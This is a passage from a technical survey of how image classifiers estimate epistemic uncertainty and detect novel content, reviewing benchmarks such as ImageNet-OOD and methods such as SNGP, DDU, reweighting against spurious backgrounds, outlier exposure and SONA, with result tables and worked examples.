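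Those faces came from the same collection as the training images, so the ensemble had already trained on similar ambiguity. Some may have been unusual in other ways, which would justify part of their high epistemic scores. The ensemble had trained only on the most popular label for each face, not the full set of votes, which may have made it harder to learn which expressions people find ambiguous.

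### What the benchmarks find

Aldomà and colleagues report that in a 2024 benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates were highly correlated and often seemed interchangeable. Toure and Stephens suggest that the way the networks were trained may explain this as much as the formula for splitting uncertainty does. Their results only partly support this, because their ratio tracks averages as label noise increases and can't show whether the two estimates are correlated across images. Aldomà and colleagues found such a correlation in small networks they trained on CIFAR-10, so it isn't limited to frozen pretrained models.

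A correlation between two estimates can't show which one is wrong. To tell, researchers need to know the right answer, as they do in Wizgall and colleagues' 2026 framework. The rank correlations found there, from 0.16 to 0.69, are low enough that noise could be affecting the estimates, but other errors could also explain them. The tests used tables of numbers, so they don't show how the same methods would treat a blurred photograph.

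## Does uncertainty rise when the content is new?

An epistemic uncertainty score that was always zero would pass every test for keeping out noise. The score should also rise on new content, such as the badger, and this needs separate tests.

Most of these tests use scores from a single trained network, because these need little extra computation. The simplest is confidence, the highest probability the network gives to any class. Low confidence indicates high total uncertainty, whatever the cause. Other scores measure how unusual the network's internal features are when it processes an input. All of these scores show how much a trained classifier reacts to something new, though none is strictly a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

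### New classes with a familiar look

Common test sets change both the classes and the look of the images. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) introduces a test set that changes the classes but keeps the look as similar as possible. The networks it tests were trained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. The new classes come from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes those 1,000, so both sets of images were collected in the same way.

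The researchers spent most of their effort removing known content. A picture labelled "frozen dessert" may show ice cream, which is a training class, so they dropped every category above or below a training class in the label hierarchy. They also dropped all living things, because everyday and biological categories overlap in ways the hierarchy doesn't record. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the training classes, which ruled out pairs like viola and violin, and six more hours removing mislabelled images. This left 31,807 images from 637 classes.

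They tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table shows five of the detectors. Energy combines the network's raw class scores, and ViM adds information from the network's internal features. ReAct caps unusually large feature values before computing a score, and the nearest-neighbour method measures the distance to similar training images. Each figure is an AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a photograph of a new class as more unusual than an image of a known class.

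| Detector | Against ordinary photographs | Against corrupted photographs | Against other artistic styles | Against sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.798 | 0.555 | 0.480 | 0.464 |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.515 | 0.389 | 0.399 |
| ViM | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.318 |
| ReAct | 0.634 | 0.414 | 0.350 | 0.369 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.593 | 0.397 | 0.369 | 0.263 |

The first column is the fairest test of the requirement, since the images look much the same. Scores do rise for new classes, but the best of the nine detectors reached an AUROC of only 0.807, well short of 1 and barely above plain confidence. On an older test set, with images from a different source, a newer detector, ASH-B, had beaten confidence by 0.901 to 0.846. It fell slightly behind confidence on ImageNet-OOD, which suggests that its earlier advantage came partly from the change in how the images looked.

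Every figure in the last two columns is below 0.5, as it was for all nine detectors. The detectors usually scored a sketch of a known object as more unusual than a photograph of an object the network had never learned. Sketches and unusual styles were probably rare or absent in training, so a rise in uncertainty on them isn't necessarily wrong. But someone who uses these scores to find new classes will mostly find sketches of known objects.

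### Is it only that sketches are further away?

When Yang and colleagues compared restyled and new-class images at similar distances from the training data, energy, ViM and ReAct were still better at detecting the changed style than the new classes. The researchers divided each set of images into 100 groups by distance from the nearest ImageNet photograph, measured with a network trained on a separate image collection. The result depends on how that network measures distance, but it makes it less likely that the restyled images were easier to detect simply because they were less like the training data.

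They also give an example with one photograph of an ostrich. The classifier labelled it correctly with almost 100% confidence, and three newer detectors rated it more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. After the researchers zoomed the picture, the classifier still labelled it an ostrich with 98% confidence, but ViM and ReAct rated it more familiar than only about 61% of the ImageNet-OOD images. For energy, the figure fell to 84%. The raw scores may have moved less than the ranks, and one picture can't show how often this happens.

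Another check used untrained networks with random weights. Nothing is familiar to such a network, so a detector should do no better or worse than guessing. The detectors did perform at chance on ImageNet-OOD, but they rated blurry photographs as unusual and noisy ones as familiar. Some of their response to corruption therefore comes from the pixels and the network's structure, not from anything the network has learned.

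Even the small gains on new classes can mislead. One newer detector, which uses the largest raw class score, had an AUROC of 0.805, against 0.798 for confidence, which is the highest class probability. The two ranked new-class images almost identically, and the newer score gained its advantage by rating *misclassified* photographs of known classes as more familiar, which makes those errors harder to catch. When the task was to flag every wrong answer, confidence scored higher, at 0.869 against 0.841.

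### When content becomes new by degrees

A later benchmark found more favourable results. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted ImageNet-21K images into eight levels of new content and eight levels of new style. They measured the two separately with CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text. For most of the eight detectors they tested, AUROC rose by nearly 0.4 from the lowest content level to the highest. For confidence, each step up in content raised AUROC by about 0.056, while each step up in style lowered it by about 0.02.

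The two benchmarks' results are compatible, because scores can rise as content gets newer and rise even more when the image is a sketch. A step in content is also not the same amount of change as a step in style, and Long and colleagues acknowledge that styles vary little in ImageNet-21K. When they generated images in 51 more varied styles, such as papercut, many detectors flagged the extreme styles more readily than the mild ones.

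Their results also show why a strong response to new content isn't enough. The nearest-neighbour detector's score rose most steeply with new content in their test, but the detector came last of nine on ImageNet-OOD. A score can rise steeply as content becomes more novel and still overlap heavily with the scores of ordinary photographs.

### New kinds of a known class

New content can still fit an existing label. Suppose all the foxes in the wildlife camera's training data were red foxes, and an Arctic fox walks past. "Fox" is still the right answer, but the classifier has less reason to be sure of it. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) tested this case by training networks to name broad categories, such as "dog" or "fungus", while leaving out some of the kinds within each category.

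On their largest dataset, with 25 broad categories, a ResNet-50 network was right 91% of the time on kinds it had trained on and 61% of the time on new kinds. Its average confidence fell only from 93% to 82%, even though its error rate more than quadrupled.

The researchers then asked whether the network reacts just as weakly to corruption. They applied 15 corruptions at five strengths to photographs of the familiar kinds. A heavy blur causes more errors than a light one and should lower confidence more, so a fair comparison had to match the loss of accuracy. For each corruption, they estimated the strength at which accuracy would fall as much as it did on the new kinds, and compared the falls in confidence at that strength. They averaged the results over every corruption that could be matched this way.

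| Dataset | Confidence lost to corruption (points) | Confidence lost to new kinds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 18.6 | 10.8 |
| Living things, 17 categories | 19.0 | 8.9 |
| Man-made objects, 26 categories | 23.1 | 16.2 |
| iNaturalist species, 25 orders | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| Average | 17.3 | 9.9 |

Because the two cases are matched on accuracy, confidence that tracked accuracy perfectly would fall by the same amount in both, about 28 points on average. It fell too little in both cases, by about 60% of the drop in accuracy under corruption and only 35% for new kinds. The iNaturalist figure is the least reliable, because only three corruptions were mild enough to match.

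Equal losses of accuracy can still have different causes. Corruption destroys detail, so some of the extra errors would remain after any amount of training. The photographs of new kinds are as sharp as the others, so most of their extra errors probably come from what the network hasn't learned. Epistemic uncertainty should signal these errors, but confidence responded to them less than to the errors from corruption. The study didn't test ensembles, so it doesn't show whether disagreement among their members would have been a better signal.

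Other scores also did poorly. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the familiar kinds, confidence flagged only 12% to 16% of the new kinds on three datasets and 6% on iNaturalist. Mahalanobis distance did slightly worse than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.47. This score measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, relative to the usual spread of features in each direction. Su and colleagues attribute the failure to the training labels. A network trained to label every breed "dog" can give all breeds nearly the same features, including breeds it has never seen. This is an example of feature collapse, in which a network gives new inputs the same internal features as familiar ones, making the new inputs hard to detect.

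The result depends heavily on training. Starting from a network that had already learned the 1,000 separate ImageNet classes raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 0.45 to 0.75. Relative to the accuracy lost, confidence also then fell by similar amounts under corruption and on new kinds. The contrast in the table therefore applies to networks trained from scratch on broad labels, and the researchers compared the two kinds of training only with ResNet-50. Variety within a category also helped. Predictions stayed well calibrated on new breeds of dog, a category with 117 kinds in training, and were most overconfident in categories with few kinds.

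### New content against a familiar background

If most foxes in the training photographs stood in fog, the fog in a photograph of a badger is a strong cue for "fox", even if the badger looks nothing like one. Ming, Yin and Li (2021) tested this kind of case in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds shown against water or land.

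The researchers trained networks on images in which the background matched the bird 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. At 50%, the background carries no information about the bird. The test images with familiar backgrounds were scenes of land and water in which neither class of bird was the subject. For comparison, they also used images with different backgrounds, including other scenes and photographs of house numbers. The table gives the AUROC of the energy score.

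| Background matches bird in training | Land and water scenes | Other scenes (iSUN) | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.885 | 0.919 | 0.957 |
| 70% | 0.810 | 0.918 | 0.956 |
| 90% | 0.798 | 0.825 | 0.933 |

Detection got worse as the correlation grew, and the land and water scenes were the hardest to detect at every level. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the bird images, the share of these scenes that also passed rose from 60% to 74%. The networks labelled about 94% of the water scenes "waterbird" and 81% of the land scenes "landbird", so they were relying on the background. The figures are uncertain because results varied a lot across the four runs, and raising the correlation from 70% to 90% made almost no difference for the land and water scenes.

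Ming and colleagues also show mathematically how a background can produce high confidence on its own. In a simplified version of their model, with both classes equally common, let s be the strength of the background cue and β a positive constant that sets how heavily the classifier relies on it. If the new content provides no evidence for either class, then

P(waterbird) = 1/(1 + exp(−2βs))

A neutral background, with s = 0, gives a probability of 0.5. If 2βs = 3, the probability is 0.95, even though there is no bird in the picture. A stronger cue can bring it as close to 1 as we like.

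Using internal features helped mainly when the background was also new. At the 70% level, Mahalanobis distance missed fewer than 1% of the images with unrelated backgrounds, while confidence missed 48%. For the land and water scenes, Mahalanobis distance still missed 69% and confidence missed 75%. A detector can therefore do very well on a standard test set because the backgrounds have changed, yet fail when a new object appears against a familiar background.

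These results are for single networks. In the shortcut study on handwritten digits, ensemble members trained with a strong shortcut disagreed *more* about an unfamiliar digit, so the same training data may affect confidence and disagreement differently.

### Do classifiers answer the wrong question?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues argue that better scores can't fix these failures. A classifier is trained to separate its training classes from each other, so it won't necessarily learn what separates those classes from everything else.

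A network trained to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks was right 95% of the time, but when shown dogs, it gave them features that overlapped almost completely with those of cats. Telling a cat from an airplane or a truck doesn't require any feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, close to guessing. Another network, trained only on cars and trucks, labelled dogs "truck" about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

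Familiar images can also be mistaken for new ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label could be right and high uncertainty is appropriate. Scores based on the network's outputs separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Measuring epistemic uncertainty separately should help with these ambiguous photographs, but it may not help with the dogs, because every member of an ensemble might learn to ignore the same features.

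To see how much information about novelty the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe, a classifier that draws one flat boundary through the feature space. They gave it examples of both known and new classes, an advantage no real detector has. It still made errors on ImageNet-OOD. Even with the largest model, pretrained on images from across the internet, its AUROC was below 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

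They call this remaining error irreducible, which is too strong. A curved boundary might separate inputs that a flat one can't, and earlier layers may hold information that the final features have lost. The probe does show that some new images are hard to recognize as new from the final features, even with the answers available.

Existing detectors performed much worse than the probe, largely because they have no way to select the features that matter. When the researchers used examples of the new classes to pick the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 0.10 on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on iNaturalist's plants and animals, so choosing the right features requires knowing in advance what kind of novelty to expect.

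Larger models help. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet photographs also accepted 77% of ImageNet-OOD images with a ResNet-50, compared with 56% with the largest model. Part of the benefit of large-scale pretraining may come from training data that already included the "new" classes. Li and colleagues found that performance jumped for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD images.

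### Does epistemic uncertainty vanish as data grow?

Li and colleagues also argue that epistemic uncertainty can't be the right way to detect new kinds of input. With unlimited training data from the known classes, they say, the posterior shrinks to a single setting of the parameters. Epistemic uncertainty is then zero for every input, including new kinds.

They support this with an experiment on a small model. They froze the features of a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained a Bayesian final layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the posterior narrowed and detection got worse, approaching that of a model with no epistemic uncertainty.

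The argument works only if the training data determine every parameter, which they don't in the linear model for shoulder height. Photographs of foxes and dogs never constrain the weight for striped faces, so the epistemic variance for a badger would still be just above 1 after a billion examples.

Without that weight, the model follows the pattern Li and colleagues describe. The variance for the badger is 1/(1 + n) after n examples, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. A Bayesian final layer on fixed features is probably much closer to this case. Photographs of airplanes, dogs and trucks probably vary every feature to some extent, so enough of them will determine all the final weights. This model has no uncertainty about the earlier layers, which control whether a badger's face changes the features at all.

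A full network has many more parameters, and different settings of them can give the same predictions for every fox and dog but different predictions for badgers. If the prior allows such settings, no number of fox and dog photographs can distinguish them. The weights on always-black pixels are a proven case, but the proof doesn't cover badgers, because a badger photograph may contain no new pixel value or simple pattern. Whether uncertainty about badgers remains then depends on the network's structure and its prior.

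The claim that epistemic uncertainty must vanish is wrong in general, but vanishing is a real risk for methods that are Bayesian only in the last layer. The paper's more basic objection doesn't depend on unlimited data. Epistemic uncertainty concerns the label, so if every plausible setting of the model's parameters labels a badger "fox", the uncertainty will be low however much the badger differs from the training data.

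### Where ensembles and other methods stand

In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (November 2026) test epistemic scores directly in a benchmark of 23 methods. The known data are ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. For ImageNet, the "near" tests use classes that resemble the known ones, and the "far" tests use textures and iNaturalist images. The table gives AUROCs for some of the methods, averaged over three runs.

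| Method | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Credal relative likelihood | 0.806 | 0.827 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| Posterior network | 0.547 | 0.564 |

The two credal methods, which represent a prediction as a set of probability distributions instead of a single distribution, had the best scores on near and far classes. The Laplace approximation, which puts a bell curve around the trained weights, did about as well as a deep ensemble. The last two methods train one network to output its own epistemic uncertainty, and both did worse than an ordinary network.

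A deep ensemble improved on a single network by 0.041 for far classes but only 0.006 for near ones. Temperature scaling did slightly better than the ensemble on near classes, although it only rescales one network's raw class scores and adds no information about which parameters are plausible. The far images come from other sources and may differ in style as well as class, so the ensemble's larger gain on them could partly be a response to style.

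The ImageNet figures may understate what ensembles can do. Hofman and colleagues started their ImageNet models from standard pretrained weights, so the members of an ensemble may have remained too similar to disagree much. They trained the CIFAR-10 networks from scratch, and there the ensemble scored 0.901 on near classes, compared with 0.872 for a single network. The credal wrapper, which also uses an ensemble but scores its predictions differently, reached 0.918. How a method turns several predictions into one score can therefore matter about as much as having several predictions.

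In all these tests, the negatives are ordinary photographs of known classes, with no blurred or foggy ones. A method could therefore do well on the benchmark and still fail to tell a new class from a known class in fog.

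## Can a model ignore nuisances without becoming blind to novelty?

A classifier learns to ignore a nuisance by discarding information about it. If photographs of foxes in fog and in clear weather carry the same label, a network does well by giving both the same internal features. But the training photographs don't show which discarded details would distinguish a new animal, such as a badger. A striped face doesn't help tell foxes from dogs, so the network can discard it along with the fog, and then no score computed from the features can detect the badger.

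This is the feature collapse that Su and colleagues observed with new breeds of dog. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) treats it as a drawback of invariance. A model that discards most of its input can perform better on the training distribution, but the discarded part may contain the evidence that the distribution has changed.

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on handwritten digits, including some deliberately ambiguous ones, and measured how densely the training features cluster around each test image's features. In two older network designs, LeNet and VGG-16, the features of clothing pictures were in regions about as dense as those of the digits. A network with constraints on its features separated clothing from digits much better.

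### Keeping distances

The constraint limits how far the network may shrink or stretch the difference between two inputs. Let h(x) be the features of input x and d(x,x′) the distance between two inputs. The two-sided bound is

L₁ d(x,x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ d(x,x′)

with 0 < L₁ < L₂. The lower side prevents collapse, because two different inputs can't share the same features. The upper side prevents a tiny change in the input, such as slight pixel noise, from moving the features a long way.

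Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, approach this bound with a method called SNGP. It works on networks built from residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input x to give x + g(x). If moving the input by a distance d changes the correction by at most αd, with α below 1, the block's output moves by between (1 − α)d and (1 + α)d. Over k such blocks, the bounds are L₁ = (1 − α)ᵏ and L₂ = (1 + α)ᵏ.

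SNGP uses spectral normalisation to keep α small. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch any input. At each training step, the method estimates this norm and, if it exceeds a chosen limit c, scales the matrix down to the limit. For example, if the norm is 3 and c is 0.9, the method multiplies all the matrix's weights by 0.3.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With ten blocks and α = 0.1, L₁ is 0.35 and L₂ is 2.6. With α = 0.5, they are about 0.001 and 58, so the network may shrink one difference a thousandfold while magnifying another. Liu and colleagues tune c on validation data rather than aiming for strict preservation. Most networks compress their input, which must lose some information, and a very tight limit pushes each block towards copying its input unchanged, which leaves little room for learning.

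SNGP also replaces the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance grows with distance from the training features. For example, with one noise-free training example and a prior variance of 1, the variance at feature distance r is 1 − exp(−r²), which is 0.01 at r = 0.1 and 0.98 at r = 2.

Mukhoti and colleagues' method, DDU, keeps the spectral normalisation but uses an ordinary final layer. After training, it fits one bell curve per class to the features. Low density under these curves indicates epistemic uncertainty, and high entropy in the network's class probabilities indicates aleatoric uncertainty. On the digits, the entropy separated clear examples from ambiguous ones. The density was similar for both, as it should be, since both kinds were in the training data.

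For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the table gives the AUROC for detecting images from three other collections.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a single network | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five, mutual information | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

DDU matched the five-network ensemble using a single network. But the familiar images in this test are ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, so the table doesn't show whether uncertainty stays flat when a familiar object is in fog.

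### Pixel distance is not distance in content

The answer depends on the distance d. Liu and colleagues assume a "suitable" distance that reflects meaningful differences between inputs. For sentences, they suggest basing it on similarity of meaning. But spectral normalisation works with Euclidean distance between inputs, which for photographs is the distance between pixel values.

In a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, brightening every pixel by 0.1 moves the image a distance of 0.1 × √10,000 = 10. Painting a badger's stripes onto the animal's face might change 100 pixels by 0.5 each, a distance of 0.5 × √100 = 5. The minimum feature movement guaranteed by the lower bound is therefore twice as large for the change in brightness as for the change of animal. A network that ignored brightness completely would violate the bound.

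The bound also doesn't determine which changes the network shrinks. In the earlier linear example, the noisy fox (1,1,0) and the badger (1,0,1) are both at distance 1 from the clean fox (1,0,0). With L₁ = 0.1 and L₂ = 2, a network may map the noisy fox to a point 0.1 from the clean fox and the badger to a point 2 away. By the variance formula above, their uncertainties would then be 0.01 and 0.98, as required. But the same bounds also allow the network to swap these distances. Only the labels push it towards the first arrangement, and they contain no information about badgers.

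### How the distance-preserving methods fared

Postels and colleagues tested whether these methods' scores separate a network's wrong answers from its right ones when the inputs are corrupted. One test used CIFAR-10 images with 15 types of corruption at five strengths. In the other, the network labeled every pixel of street scenes from a driving simulator. Its training scenes had midday sun, and the test scenes added rain and progressively lower sun, down to dusk.

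| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 (AUROC) | Simulated driving (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a single network | 0.782 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.467 |

They conclude that SNGP is the only single-pass method that consistently beats plain entropy, although it was very slightly behind in the simulator. DDU did worst on both tests, and in the simulator it tended to give slightly lower uncertainty to pixels it got wrong than to those it got right.

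This test is somewhat unfair to DDU's density, which is meant to measure only epistemic uncertainty. Some errors on a badly blurred image come from lost detail, which the density isn't meant to capture. Still, it was worse than random guessing for deciding when to trust the driving network. Postels and colleagues suggest that feature density changes with many things that don't affect whether an answer is right.

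They also varied the strength of the constraint, using digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. If the uncertainty estimates were good because the features preserved distances, a stronger constraint should have helped. They found no clear benefit for SNGP, DDU or a related method, and suspect that Euclidean distance means little for images. Only MIR clearly improved, and it trains the features to retain enough information to reconstruct the input, without constraining distances.

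Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, question whether the constraint is needed. They measured collapse in each layer by the share of feature variation that lies within classes rather than between them. In an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, this share fell below 0.2, their cutoff for collapse, well before the last layer. Spectral normalisation delayed the fall until the last layer. But the ordinary network had middle layers that hadn't collapsed and could already classify the images about as well as the last one.

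Density can also be measured at a middle layer, without changing the network. With digits as the known content and clothing as the new, this raised the AUROC of VGG-16 from 0.93 to 1.00. ResNet-18, a newer design, scored 0.99 with or without spectral normalisation, and the same with the middle layer. So the information about novelty was still inside the network, but collapse had hidden it from scores computed at the last layer. However, clothing looks nothing like digits, so this was an easy test. A middle layer that preserves more variation within a class probably also preserves more familiar noise, such as fog.

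### Breaking the link between background and label

These methods do not identify the nuisance, whereas Zhang and Ranganath (2023) begin by naming it in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They address the failure that Ming and colleagues found, in which a classifier recognises the background and so mistakes a new object for a familiar one.

The first step is to weight each training example by p(y)/p(y|z), where y is the label and z the nuisance. Suppose the wildlife camera has taken 50 photographs of foxes, 45 of them in fog, and 50 of dogs, 5 of them in fog. Foxes appear in half of all the photographs but in 90% of the foggy ones.

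| Photographs | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox in fog | 45 | 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 | 25 |
| Fox in clear air | 5 | 0.5/0.1 = 5 | 25 |
| Dog in fog | 5 | 0.5/0.1 = 5 | 25 |
| Dog in clear air | 45 | 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 | 25 |

In the weighted data, fog carries no information about the animal, so relying on it doesn't help the classifier. However, five photographs of foxes in clear air now count as much as 45 foggy ones, which also amplifies any oddities in those five. Reweighting would not work if the camera had never photographed a fox in clear air.

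This step is enough for scores based on the network's outputs, such as confidence. It is not enough for scores based on features, which can still describe the background even when the final layer ignores it. A badger in fog then resembles the known animals in every feature that describes fog. Removing those features loses nothing that could help distinguish the badger from a fox in the same fog.

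Zhang and Ranganath remove them with a penalty, so that the network minimises

weighted classification loss + λ I(z; h(x), y)

The second term is the mutual information between the nuisance and the features and label taken together. When the nuisance has only a few possible values, a second network, trained to predict the nuisance from the features and the label, provides the estimate. The penalty grows as that network's predictions improve.

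The penalty has to use the weighted data. In the original photographs, knowing that the animal is a fox gives 0.53 bits of information about the fog. A feature that identified foxes perfectly would therefore incur a penalty, and the network would have to discard information that identifies foxes in order to remove information about the fog. In the weighted data, the same feature gives 0 bits about the fog.

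The penalty must also include the label. In Zhang and Ranganath's example, the content y and the nuisance z are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network's only feature is y + z, minus 1 whenever the sum exceeds 1. This feature is spread evenly from 0 to 1 whatever z is, so it alone gives no information about z. Suppose new content has y between −1 and 0. A known input with y = 0.3 and z = 0.9 has a feature of 0.2, and so does a new one with y = −0.5 and z = 0.7. Half of all new inputs have features in the known range, whereas using y alone as the feature would separate new inputs from known ones perfectly. The joint penalty rules out the bad feature because z can be calculated from that feature and y together.

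In their main comparison, Zhang and Ranganath repeated Ming and colleagues' test on waterbirds and landbirds. Backgrounds matched the bird 70% of the time, and scenes of land and water were the new content. Reweighting raised the AUROC of the energy score from 0.821 to 0.869, a gain of about twice its standard error over four runs. Ming and colleagues had given the same background information to five existing methods for coping with changed conditions, and these scored between 0.811 and 0.829. Zhang and Ranganath trace part of that failure to the mistake described above, since one of the five, DANN, in effect requires independence in the original data.

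The penalty generally improved novelty detection with Mahalanobis distance, but it had side effects. When backgrounds matched 90% of the time and house numbers were the new content, it raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 0.990 to 1.000 but lowered that of confidence from 0.915 to 0.698. When backgrounds matched 70% of the time, it also lowered accuracy on the birds from 93% to 89%. The penalty removed only some of the background information from the features, as a separate classifier could still use them to identify the background with an AUROC of 0.74, down from 0.92.

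Someone has to label the background of every training photograph, which takes a lot of work. Zhang and Ranganath found that the outer border of each picture could replace the label with similar results, as long as the object is in the middle. The border works for scenery, but fog and blur cover the object too, so the border would be a cruder substitute for a label of those, though perhaps still a usable one.

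### Training on the nuisance

If a nuisance is easy to produce, developers can add it to the training images and keep the labels unchanged. In the linear example, this made the noise familiar to the ideal reasoner without reducing its sensitivity to badgers.

A neural network trained to ignore nuisances could lose some of its sensitivity to new content. Heavy blur removes fine detail, so a network trained to recognise blurred foxes learns to depend on coarse shapes. A badger's stripes may then have less influence on the network's features, even in a sharp photograph. Training with random colour changes could likewise make the network less able to detect a species that differs from the known ones mainly in colour. Li and colleagues point out that such training aims to keep predictions the same when the input changes, so those predictions can't also signal the change. This is the desired result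 for a familiar nuisance, but it does harm when the altered feature matters.

Bayesian methods don't combine straightforwardly with altered images, so Izmailov and colleagues left such images out of their experiments. Suppose a developer makes ten noisy copies of each of the 100 examples in the linear model and treats all 1,000 as independent. The variance of the muzzle weight w₁ falls from 1/101 to 1/1,001 although the developer has still measured only 100 animals, so the model becomes overconfident about the content as well as the noise.

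### A prior that shrinks unused weights

Izmailov and colleagues change the prior instead of the data. Their prior for the weights in a network's first layer is a bell curve centred on zero with covariance

aΣ + εI

where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, a sets the overall scale and ε is a small constant. In a direction where the inputs vary a lot, the weights are free to be large. In a direction where they never vary, such as a pixel that is always black, the prior variance is only ε, so later noise there hardly moves the prediction.

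The prior made Bayesian networks more accurate on most corrupted images, especially noisy ones, and brought them roughly level with deep ensembles. It doesn't help when the nuisance varies in training and correlates with the label. In one experiment, ten added pixels indicated each digit's class during training but not afterwards. These pixels varied widely, so the prior allowed them large weights, and a fully connected network was 87% accurate, compared with 91% under an ordinary prior.

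In the linear example, the prior also keeps epistemic uncertainty from rising on new content, because it acts like the blanket prior that made the badger look familiar.

In an image network, the answer depends on where the novelty lies. A badger's stripes are made of light and dark edges, which are also common in photographs of foxes and dogs. The first-layer weights that respond to these edges therefore keep a wide prior. All the later layers do too, because Izmailov and colleagues use an ordinary prior there. So the new prior should have little effect on the network's uncertainty about most badgers.

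But suppose every training photograph came from a night camera that records only shades of grey. The red, green and blue values of each pixel always match, so the prior allows almost no weight on differences between them. If the camera later takes a colour picture of an animal whose markings show only in colour, the plausible networks will all nearly ignore the markings, so they won't disagree about them. The experiments measured accuracy and calibration only on known classes, so they don't show how often real novelty lies in differences that the prior suppresses.

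### Training on outliers

Another approach is to show the network examples from outside its classes. Outlier exposure trains the network on the known classes as usual, and also on a second set of images whose target is an equal probability for every class.

In an ensemble trained with outlier exposure, every member would ideally assign probability one half each to "fox" and "dog" when shown a badger, as it would for a fox in thick, familiar fog. Because the members agree, the standard split would count all the uncertainty as aleatoric. Outlier exposure can therefore make total uncertainty more useful for detecting new content while making disagreement between members less useful.

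Li and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and another with added outliers from a different photograph collection. The second was better at detecting most collections of new classes, but not handwritten digits, which look unlike any photograph. On images of known classes under covariate shift, its accuracy was more than 10% lower than the first's. They attribute the loss to training the network to be uncertain over a large and varied set of inputs. If the outliers also differ from the known images in style, the network can meet its training objective by becoming uncertain whenever the style is unfamiliar, and it will then be uncertain about known classes in unfamiliar styles too.

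A separate class for "anything else" avoids the confusion with fog, because the badger goes in that class while the foggy fox stays split between "fox" and "dog". Li and colleagues tried this with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which have more in common with a porcupine than with a cup.

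### Outliers that share the background

If outliers differ from the known images in both content and surroundings, a network can learn to spot them by the surroundings. *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) introduces SONA, a method for generating outliers that change only the content. SONA uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step, guided by a text label.

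SONA takes a training photograph, say of a barn, adds a random amount of noise, and has the generator remove it. At each step, it compares the generator's output with the label "barn" to its output without a label. The regions where the two differ most presumably show the barn, so SONA steers them away from that label. It preserves the regions where they differ least, which presumably show something incidental, and adds a new label, such as "airliner", everywhere else. The resulting image keeps much of the original setting but shows a different object.

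The classifier trains on these pictures with the equal-probability target. An extra term pushes the features of each outlier away from those of the photograph it came from, so the network must learn to detect what changed. The researchers used 200 ImageNet classes as the known content and took the new labels from the other 800. The table gives AUROCs for new classes that closely resemble the known ones ("near") and for more distinct images ("far"), and accuracy on the known classes.

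| Training | Near | Far | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, scored by confidence | 0.833 | 0.901 | 86.4 |
| Real outliers (outlier exposure) | 0.848 | 0.890 | 85.8 |
| Generated from text alone (DreamOOD) | 0.806 | 0.923 | 85.8 |
| SONA | 0.884 | 0.959 | 86.6 |

Much of SONA's gain comes from the step that actively preserves the nuisance. Without that step, SONA scored 0.846 on near classes, about the same as training with real outliers. Training with DreamOOD's pictures, which share neither content nor setting with the training photographs, gave worse results on near classes than training without outliers.

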